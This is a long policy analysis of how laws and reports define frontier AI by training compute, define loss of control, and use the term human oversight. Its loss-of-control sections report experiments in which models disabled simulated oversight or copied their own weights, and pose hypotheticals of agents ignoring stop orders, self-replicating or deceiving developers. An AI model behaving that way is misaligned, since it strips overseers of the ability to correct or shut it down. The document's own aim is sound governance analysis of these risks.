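Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations.

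Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of a compute threshold. They favored such a threshold because it is simple and objective, and because anyone who can pay for that much computation, then around $100 million or more, can probably also pay for compliance. They also suggested exempting models below 10^26, at least initially, to avoid burdening small and academic developers.

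President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number. The drafters avoided the word "frontier" and used the term "dual-use foundation models", which they defined partly by dangerous capabilities. They gave three examples of these capabilities, which match three of the four in *Frontier AI Regulation* and leave out disinformation. Both texts describe the evasion of human control by deception and obfuscation in nearly the same words. The wording very probably passed from one to the other or came from a common source. In practice the number mattered more than the capabilities, because until the Commerce Department set better criteria, companies had to report on models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

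The EU's AI Act treats the computation used to train a model as evidence of its capabilities. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends on "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, which is close to the Bletchley definition. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

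California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities or how it compares with other models. The law addresses catastrophic risk through the duties it places on developers, and the heaviest duties depend on revenue. Only "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to publish a safety framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

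The laws also differ in what counts towards the total. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A recital of the EU AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations for training and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would exceed the EU threshold only because the synthetic data counts.

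The model with a total of 5 × 10^25 operations is realistic in size, since Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

| Text | What decides | Result for a model with 5 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Whether the model could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities | Depends on the model; outside if a regulator adopts the suggested exemption below 10^26 |
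| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Comparison with the most advanced models | Very probably frontier AI in November 2023; in December 2026 it depends on what the model can do |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | No report, because it has half the required amount; a mainly biological model would have been 500 times over its line |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 | Five times the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks unless it rebuts the presumption |
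| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model |

The same model therefore brings binding duties in the EU but none under SB 53. No experiment has shown that dangerous capabilities begin at either threshold, so the model's dangers don't explain this difference. If the developer uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning after release, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under SB 53. Another company that modifies the original model may acquire duties in the EU. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat that company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, here about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

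### Frontier models below California's line

Figures that Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026 make the Californian definition look out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and considers computation an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

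His totals apparently include the later stages of training, which California's law also counts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. If Anthropic counts roughly as the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law, including some that were among the best in the world when they came out.

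SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. The company would then have to maintain a safety framework. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the smaller Claude models would not be covered by this requirement. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less forthcoming competitor could legally release a model below the threshold without one.

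Anderljung and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that the same amount of computation would produce greater capabilities over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, for instance, what took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. They suggested a threshold that falls automatically according to how new models perform on standard tests, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

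Computation becomes cheaper, so each year more developers can afford to cross any given threshold, and lowering the threshold would also make this problem worse. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this complaint about a federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he called the draft "Anthropic-written" and predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models.

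Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison considerably. If some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks could still be right about the very largest models and about the burden on small companies. A fixed threshold can cover too many developers and too few dangerous models at the same time, and raising or lowering it eases one problem but worsens the other.

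Outsiders also find it hard to check the number. Nesov had guessed that one recent generation of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and changed his view after Kaplan's disclosure. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that training a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods, which would be large enough to monitor. His estimate rests on several guesses about unpublished details, but he is right that the relevant quantity is the minimum computation needed for a dangerous model, rather than the average for a good one.

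Some researchers would prefer to measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for common limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

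### "Frontier" as a name for certain firms

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, "frontier" took on a meaning that required neither computing power nor danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits' focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These are voluntary, like the company pledges made at Seoul, but their subject is not the dangers of a company's strongest models, as it was in the Seoul pledges.

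In the first of two commitments, companies agreed to analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, wanted evidence about jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation. The second commitment is to strengthen evaluation across languages and local contexts. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* connects this commitment with India's many widely spoken languages and the market opportunity they represent.

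A company could keep the first commitment by publishing statistics on how many people use its chatbot to write job applications. The chatbot would not have to be dangerous, large or better than its rivals. "Frontier" here seems to identify the kind of company the organisers wanted to take part. Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* quotes the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on "leading frontier AI companies along with our own AI companies". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names the Indian participants Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket "alongside global frontier AI firms". In this usage, the Indian companies joined the frontier commitments without being frontier companies. The older association with safety persists in Fortune's subheading for the pledges, "A pair of safety commitments".

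The change added a worthwhile requirement that the Seoul companies had not promised, multilingual evaluation. A system that works badly in Tamil serves its Tamil-speaking users poorly, whether or not it could help make a weapon. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the requirement clear but non-binding and credit years of research and advocacy for it.

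In practice, the multilingual commitment can also cover severe hazards. The industry body Frontier Model Forum cites it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Emerging evidence suggests that safeguards work less well in languages other than English. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because the fault may lie in the model or in the filters around it. A company could therefore fulfil the commitment by running exactly the tests that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, or by testing only harmless tasks such as translating recipes.

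In its July 2026 report, the UN's scientific panel also uses "frontier" when discussing concentration of capacity, meaning that few companies and countries have the means to build the strongest models. Being at the frontier is an advantage in this usage, whereas Anderljung and colleagues treated it as a reason for extra scrutiny. A government that follows the panel's usage might reasonably spend money on access and training, and one that follows the researchers' usage might favour inspections. The two concerns are compatible, but "frontier AI policy" could refer to either.

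In November 2026 a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, returned to defining frontier AI by capability. Its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), covers models at the frontier in general-purpose or specialised domains, as well as agents, groups of agents and robots built on them. The report explicitly sets no threshold for parameters or training computation, and the boundary depends partly on a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. The model with 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore fall outside the definition as a chatbot but meet it once someone lets the model run code and control a laboratory. This approach is closer to how harm happens than any count of operations, but a developer would struggle to know in advance whether customers will use its model in a way that meets the definition.

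### Combining the tests

Capability is the strongest basis for a safety rule, since a model harms people through what it can do, but it is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warns that capability-based rules rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. A regulator also needs to decide whether to look closely at a model before training, when there is nothing to evaluate.

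The case for defining the frontier by developer is that much of what a regulator cares about concerns the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper for regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research, partly because a single model is a poor guide to a developer's overall activities. Anthropic's figures strengthen their argument, because a company-wide rule can cover a capable model that needed little computation. But a revenue test would exclude a start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing, however dangerous its model. If the definition covers only companies that sign a pledge, as in New Delhi, a company can avoid it by not signing.

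Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento both combined tests, but in different ways. California defines a frontier model by computing power and uses revenue only to decide how much its developer must do. A dangerous model below 10^26 operations is therefore not covered unless the legislature changes the definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement the law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards, and the definition will matter more if developers' duties grow.

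The EU's rule accommodates Kaplan's figures better because its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it. But the Commission has to find that model first, and the developer has no duty to notify the Commission.

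## Loss of control: what is lost, by whom, and whether it can be regained

A definition of frontier AI settles which models a rule covers, but not which events the rule is meant to prevent. Many of the texts since 2023 name loss of control as one such event. The term generally means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but definitions differ widely in degree. It can cover a programmer who cannot halt a program for ten minutes or the permanent displacement of the human race by machines. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a former risk modeller at Britain's AI Safety Institute calls the term "quite slippery".

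### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly"

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 gives an influential definition of loss of control. It describes scenarios in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Control here means the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. A bad answer from a chatbot is not a loss of control in this sense, because the user can close the window and the company can withdraw the model.

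Loss of control can be divided into active and passive forms. In active loss, the system undermines control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or by making itself hard to shut down. This need not be an accident, since someone could build a system to resist interference. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful control. The House of Lords Library adopted the distinction in a briefing for the British parliament, which lists several causes of passive loss. Decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, people may trust automated decisions too much, and competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

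The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has a different condition, that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The old wording depends on whether there is a clear way to regain control, and the new one on how costly regaining it would be. Suppose that copies of a system have spread through a country's data centres, and the government could stop them by cutting off the electricity for a month. This fits the 2026 definition better than the 2025 one, because the way to regain control is clear but extremely costly. The 2025 definition fits better if engineers have no idea for two days how to stop a system and then find a simple fix.

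The 2026 wording covers cases where regaining control is extremely difficult but still possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had found it unclear whether the old wording covered such cases.

Passive loss now appears only in a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy for similar scenarios. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 text also dealt mostly with active loss. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 definition but brings passive loss back under it. The paper divides losses that are extremely costly to reverse into adversarial ones, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones. Accidental losses include the case of a society that has depended on AI so long that it has lost the skills to survive without it. The definition's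 meaning has therefore drifted without a change of wording, since it excludes gradual dependence in its original chapter and includes it in Gruetzemacher's paper.

The definition also affects how researchers describe experiments. According to the 2026 report, loss of control requires a system that can undermine control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. In a laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own weights. The report treats such results as early signs of the relevant capabilities, though a looser definition would count some of them as small losses of control.

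### Apollo's three grades

Stix and colleagues thought policymakers needed more than one threshold, and proposed three grades. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The grades depend on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

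They derived the grades from scenarios in existing literature. From 130 works, they kept passages that explained in causal detail how a bad outcome would come about and fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Of those 12, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation.

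They used economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on a logarithmic scale where $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

Stix and colleagues set the threshold for bounded loss at $1.4 billion, or about 62 points. They based the amount on a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyber-attack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. A deleted database that cost its owner $1 million would score 41 and count as a deviation.

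The data support the grades less well than the two-axis graph suggests. Both coordinates of each event come from the same dollar estimate, so the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but persistent. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, too much to count as a deviation, so that lowest grade is based on a government threshold rather than on the literature. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact and invite others to find better measures.

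Seven months later, Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defined loss of control more simply, as a scenario in which humans no longer control an AI system "and its impacts". Including impacts matters because they can outlast the system. If an agent publishes private medical records before its operator shuts it down, the operator regains control of the agent but not of the records.

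### What control consists of

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses an account of control from safety engineering, in which control means keeping a system within limits called safety constraints. A controller, which can be a person or a program, monitors a process through sensors and acts to correct it. Control has failed when the process leaves its limits, even if nobody has been hurt.

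On this view, people can lose control without any AI resisting them, for example if a stop command arrives late or a dashboard shows old data. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become hazardous even if each AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. So far, their framework covers only a simple arrangement, not groups of agents or systems with no single controller.

They also describe a disagreement about whether loss of control is itself a harm. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. The other view, which they attribute to Francesca Gomez, is that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm whatever happens next. A legislator who accepted Gomez's view would have no reason to wait for an injury before calling a loss of control an incident.

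*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can achieve rather than by what a machine does. People are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to choose and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Their subsidiary goals must also be compatible with their main ones. People can therefore lose control without an AI gaining it. A loss is also relative to a particular person or group, and to a level, so someone can lose control of a detail but keep control of what matters to them.

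Chin and colleagues complain that even extensive discussions of loss of control do not first define control. This is a little unfair to the 2025 safety report, which defined it, though only in a sentence. Chin and colleagues' own definition is probably too broad for a law, since floods and incompetent officials can also prevent people from achieving their goals. The idea that control has levels is more useful, because many disputes about whether someone has lost control are about which level matters.

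### Bletchley and Brussels

Before hosting the Bletchley summit, the UK government used the researchers' term in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which lists "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as risks for the summit to discuss. In the summit's declaration, the signatories instead wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An "issue" of control can be minor or brief and need not involve any loss. Negotiators may have softened the wording so that sceptical governments could sign.

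The clause is narrower about causes. It covers only unintended issues that relate to alignment, so a system that someone built to resist shutdown would fall under "intentional misuse", the other risk in the same sentence. The reference to alignment adds little precision. A researcher at CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, notes in the centre's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

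The EU's definition is easier to apply. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It lists possible sources, including misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking. The definition does not address regaining control. Stix and colleagues argue that some existing events already qualify, such as a model cheating on a test instead of doing the task. They also mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Neither event would meet the 2025 safety report's definition.

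Their reading depends on the word "or". If losing one of the three abilities is enough, a model that nobody can reliably direct counts as a loss of control even though anyone can switch it off. If people have to lose all of them, which is how we usually understand "lost the ability to read or write", neither example counts.

The difference between the Code and the safety report more likely comes from their purposes than from separate communities having written them. The report describes a possible catastrophe, while the Code sets out what companies should look for. The communities overlap, since Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter.

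A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, is broader still. It counts a system as out of control in several cases, including when it acts contrary to its instructions, works beyond its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism. Only the last item on the bill's list, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

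### California's separate tests

California's SB 53 refers to control in three places, with different tests. One is the legislature's findings, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), which include loss of control among the catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Another is the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition also requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

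The threshold for a reportable incident is much lower. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the wording as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so one injured person is enough. The law does not define loss of control, so a developer whose model has injured someone has to decide whether people had lost control of it or it had merely malfunctioned.

The texts also differ on who has to lose control. The safety reports use the word "anyone", so a system that one person still controls does not count. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, considers only whether a human operator can still prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions the developer or the user. If a criminal instructs a model to resist its developer's attempts to shut it down, the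 model evades its developer's control but still obeys the criminal. The safety reports' definition does not cover this case, at least until the criminal can no longer stop the model either.

### China's usage

A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 as guidance, not law. The framework classed the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable as an ethical risk. Its official English version describes future systems that acquire resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This is an extreme form of active loss, and the description does not mention whether people could regain control.

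Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. It also uses the Chinese term, *shikong*, for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that case, people lose control over who has dangerous knowledge, and the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. English-speaking researchers would normally call this misuse. If Chinese and American officials agreed to prevent "loss of control", the Chinese side could reasonably think the agreement covered a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, while the Americans thought it did not.

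The World Internet Conference committee has Chinese and foreign members and does not speak for the Chinese government. Its November 2026 report lists loss of control over "highly autonomous systems" and the proliferation of dangerous capabilities as separate examples of catastrophic and existential risk, and describes that whole category as widespread and difficult to reverse.

| Text | How complete the loss is | How lasting it is | Cause | Is harm necessary? |
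|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Outside anyone's control | No clear path to regaining control | Mainly a system that undermines control; also over-reliance | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Outside anyone's control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | A system that undermines control | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Three grades | From easy to contain to permanent | Misalignment or another malfunction | Yes, though inconvenience is enough for the lowest grade |
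| Chin and colleagues | Someone cannot set goals and reliably achieve them | Not stated | Anything | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Issues" of any size | Not stated | Unintended and related to alignment | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not stated | Open list | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Any of several departures from instructions, rules or intended scope | Not stated | Any | Only for the catch-all item |
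| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Model evades its developer or user | Not stated | The model's own conduct | A foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, reportable incident | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Death or bodily injury |
| China's framework, 2024 | System tries to seize control from humans | Not stated | The system's own pursuit of power | No |

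### An agent that keeps working for ten minutes

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to stop, but it keeps editing files. After ten minutes, the programmer finds out how to revoke its access and restores the files from a backup.

This incident is not loss of control under either edition of the safety report. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation. It clearly qualifies as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the agent acted contrary to its instructions. The programmer could not reliably direct the agent, but whether that is enough under the EU Code depends on how "or" is read. California does not require anyone to report the incident, because nobody was hurt.

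The cause of a loss of control may be anything from a bug to misalignment. The stop message could have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current task, or the agent could have read it and carried on because stopping would have left the task incomplete. Only the second explanation fits the Bletchley Declaration's reference to alignment. For Barrett and colleagues, the cause does not affect whether control failed. If the safety constraint required the agent to stop within five seconds, control failed once the agent ran past that limit, whatever the reason. The remedy does depend on the cause, because faster message handling will not fix an agent that reads the message and ignores it.

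Chin and colleagues' idea of levels explains why people might reasonably disagree about this case. The programmer lost control of the session, but the company kept control of its product, and its customers may never have noticed.

### A society that cannot take decisions back

Suppose that over twenty years a country hands decisions about welfare payments, bank loans and electricity supply to AI systems. The systems follow every instruction. The officials who used to do the work have retired and nobody has replaced them. The government could switch the systems off in a minute, but payments would stop and parts of the grid would fail.

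This case is passive loss of control as the 2025 safety report described it, but it is debatable whether a system that still obeys instructions is "outside of anyone's control". The cost of taking the decisions back fits the 2026 wording well, but the 2026 chapter covers only active loss. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because its nature is uncertain. The EU definition doesn't apply, because people can still direct, modify and shut down each model. SB 53 doesn't apply either, because no model has evaded anyone and no incident has occurred. The Bletchley clause fits poorly, because the systems do what people intend them to do.

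Chin and colleagues' definition covers this case most clearly, because the government can no longer set itself the goal of paying welfare another way and expect to achieve it. Gruetzemacher also includes such a society. For accidental losses, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. These would work for a group of agents that are draining a market of cash, but they fit this society badly because the government has no other way to pay welfare if the systems stop.

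### What each choice does to duties

If a duty to report begins only when people cannot regain control, the report will come too late to help. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers on Monday, and by Friday its developer has found and deleted four copies. The developer cannot know whether a fifth exists, so it cannot say whether control is gone for good. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies behind. He sees no need for response plans in scenarios where regaining control is "impossible", and recommends making those scenarios less likely in advance.

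Irreversibility is a better basis for duties that apply before release, because it concerns what could happen and nobody has to establish that control has already been lost. The World Internet Conference committee recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where consequences may be hard to reverse. Developers should also set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system.

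A loose definition creates the opposite problem if meeting it triggers a report. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 continues for more than a minute after a stop instruction, the company has ten cases a day, or 3,650 a year. Most would be ordinary faults, and a regulator could easily miss a serious one. Stix and colleagues worry about a related kind of "crying wolf", in which people use the term for minor events and then may come to regard loss of control itself as a remote and speculative threat.

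The EU Code avoids much of this by using its loose definition mainly for risk assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that providers following the Code must always assess. This requirement applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. If the definition is too broad, providers do some unnecessary analysis, but the regulator does not receive thousands of alarms.

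California's requirement of death or injury is easier to verify than irreversibility, and it keeps the number of reports small. But it excludes near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. If the model that copied itself to outside servers hurt nobody, the event would not meet this part of the incident definition. Another part would cover the event if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

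A graded scale could reduce the problem if people can apply the grades during an event. Apollo's grades depend on cost, which is often unknown for months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead proposes five warning levels, starting at level 0, which means nobody has observed signs of loss of control in research, testing or production. People can observe signs such as a model circumventing a shutdown mechanism as they happen. A regulator could also require developers to record which of the three abilities in the EU definition people lost, and for how long. A developer could then log the ten-minute case as a brief failure to direct an agent, without declaring an emergency.

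None of these solutions would do much for the dependent society. The EU and California place the duties on developers, who would see only satisfied customers. Stix and colleagues advise that organisations using AI give each system only the permissions its task requires, but in this example each permission may have been reasonable when officials granted it. The government departments that rely on the systems are better placed than developers to notice the problem. The 2026 safety report mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether their staff have become too dependent on AI, but none of the laws and codes in the table requires them.

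## Human oversight: one phrase for decisions, weapons and autonomous systems

Most of the texts that warn about losing control of AI also call for human oversight, which generally means that people can monitor a system and correct or reverse what it does. Hardly anyone objects to the phrase, and governments apply it very broadly. The United Nations scientific panel quotes a passage of the Global Digital Compact in which governments say they want to "ensure human oversight of technology" as a whole.

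Drafters use "human oversight" and its near-synonym "human control" for three different duties: reviewing automated decisions about a person, such as a refused loan; exercising human judgement over the use of force; and being able to correct or stop a system that may act against the people running it. A government can fulfil one of these duties well and neglect the other two.

| Duty | Who oversees | What they must be able to do | What counts as failure |
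|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing decisions | The official, clerk or doctor handling the case | Understand the output, disagree with it and change the result | A wrong decision stands because nobody could correct it, or nobody did |
| Judgement over force | Commanders and weapon operators | Know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and call it off | A weapon attacks something that no person chose or would have approved |
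| Correcting or stopping a system | The developer, or whoever runs the system | See what the system is doing, interrupt it and undo its actions, even if it works against them | The system hides what it does, or carries on after an order to stop |

### Reviewing automated decisions

In paragraph 6(k) of resolution 78/265, the General Assembly encourages states to promote human oversight of AI systems that make or support decisions affecting end users. Its examples are "review of automated decisions and related processes", human alternatives to automated decisions, and effective redress for people harmed by such decisions. All three are for people who have received a decision and may want to contest it. The Assembly does not say who should do the review or how thorough it must be, so a ministry could plausibly claim to follow the paragraph by opening an appeals desk.

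Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much more specific. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The EU deferred these duties by 16 months, so they begin to apply in December 2027.

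It can be unclear whether a human made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore cannot rely on a clerk's signature alone to show that a person decided.

### Judgement over the use of force

The General Assembly limited resolution 78/265 to non-military systems, and the EU AI Act exempts military ones. Diplomats have dealt with human control of weapons separately, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" there from 2013. Supporters of the phrase want a person to understand and decide on individual attacks, or at least to set tight limits on where, when and against what a weapon may act.

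The United States preferred a different wording. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates argued in Geneva in 2018 that what mattered was whether a weapon carried out its commander's intentions, which did not always require manual control. On this view, a commander who sets a missile-defence system to fire at anything on a certain trajectory has already exercised judgement. Later drafts in Geneva combined the two positions as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which each side could interpret in its own way.

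The General Assembly has not settled the matter either. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, its first on autonomous weapons, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on "the role of humans in the use of force", without saying what that role should be. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to call for consultations in New York. In resolution 79/239, adopted the same month, it addressed military AI more broadly and affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle. Under that law, people have to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. This gives "judgement" some content, because a person must be able to make these assessments to exercise it.

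Lack of time often makes human oversight difficult. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado over Iraq, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A human decided to fire, but the crew had about a minute and little independent information. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine targets independently. If the magazine is right, officers approved the targets but probably exercised little judgement.

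### Stopping a system that may resist

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the phrase "meaningful human oversight" twice, with different meanings. In paragraph 1.1, the ministers list it among general principles such as privacy, transparency and accountability, where a reader could easily take it to mean the review of decisions.

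In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognise that a model may be able, or inclined, to "evade human oversight", for example by bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission. They want to prevent misuse and misalignment by working with developers on safeguards, "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". Oversight now has to work on a system that may resist it. "Capacity" is a sensible word here because nobody can watch every action of a fast agent, but someone has to be able to step in.

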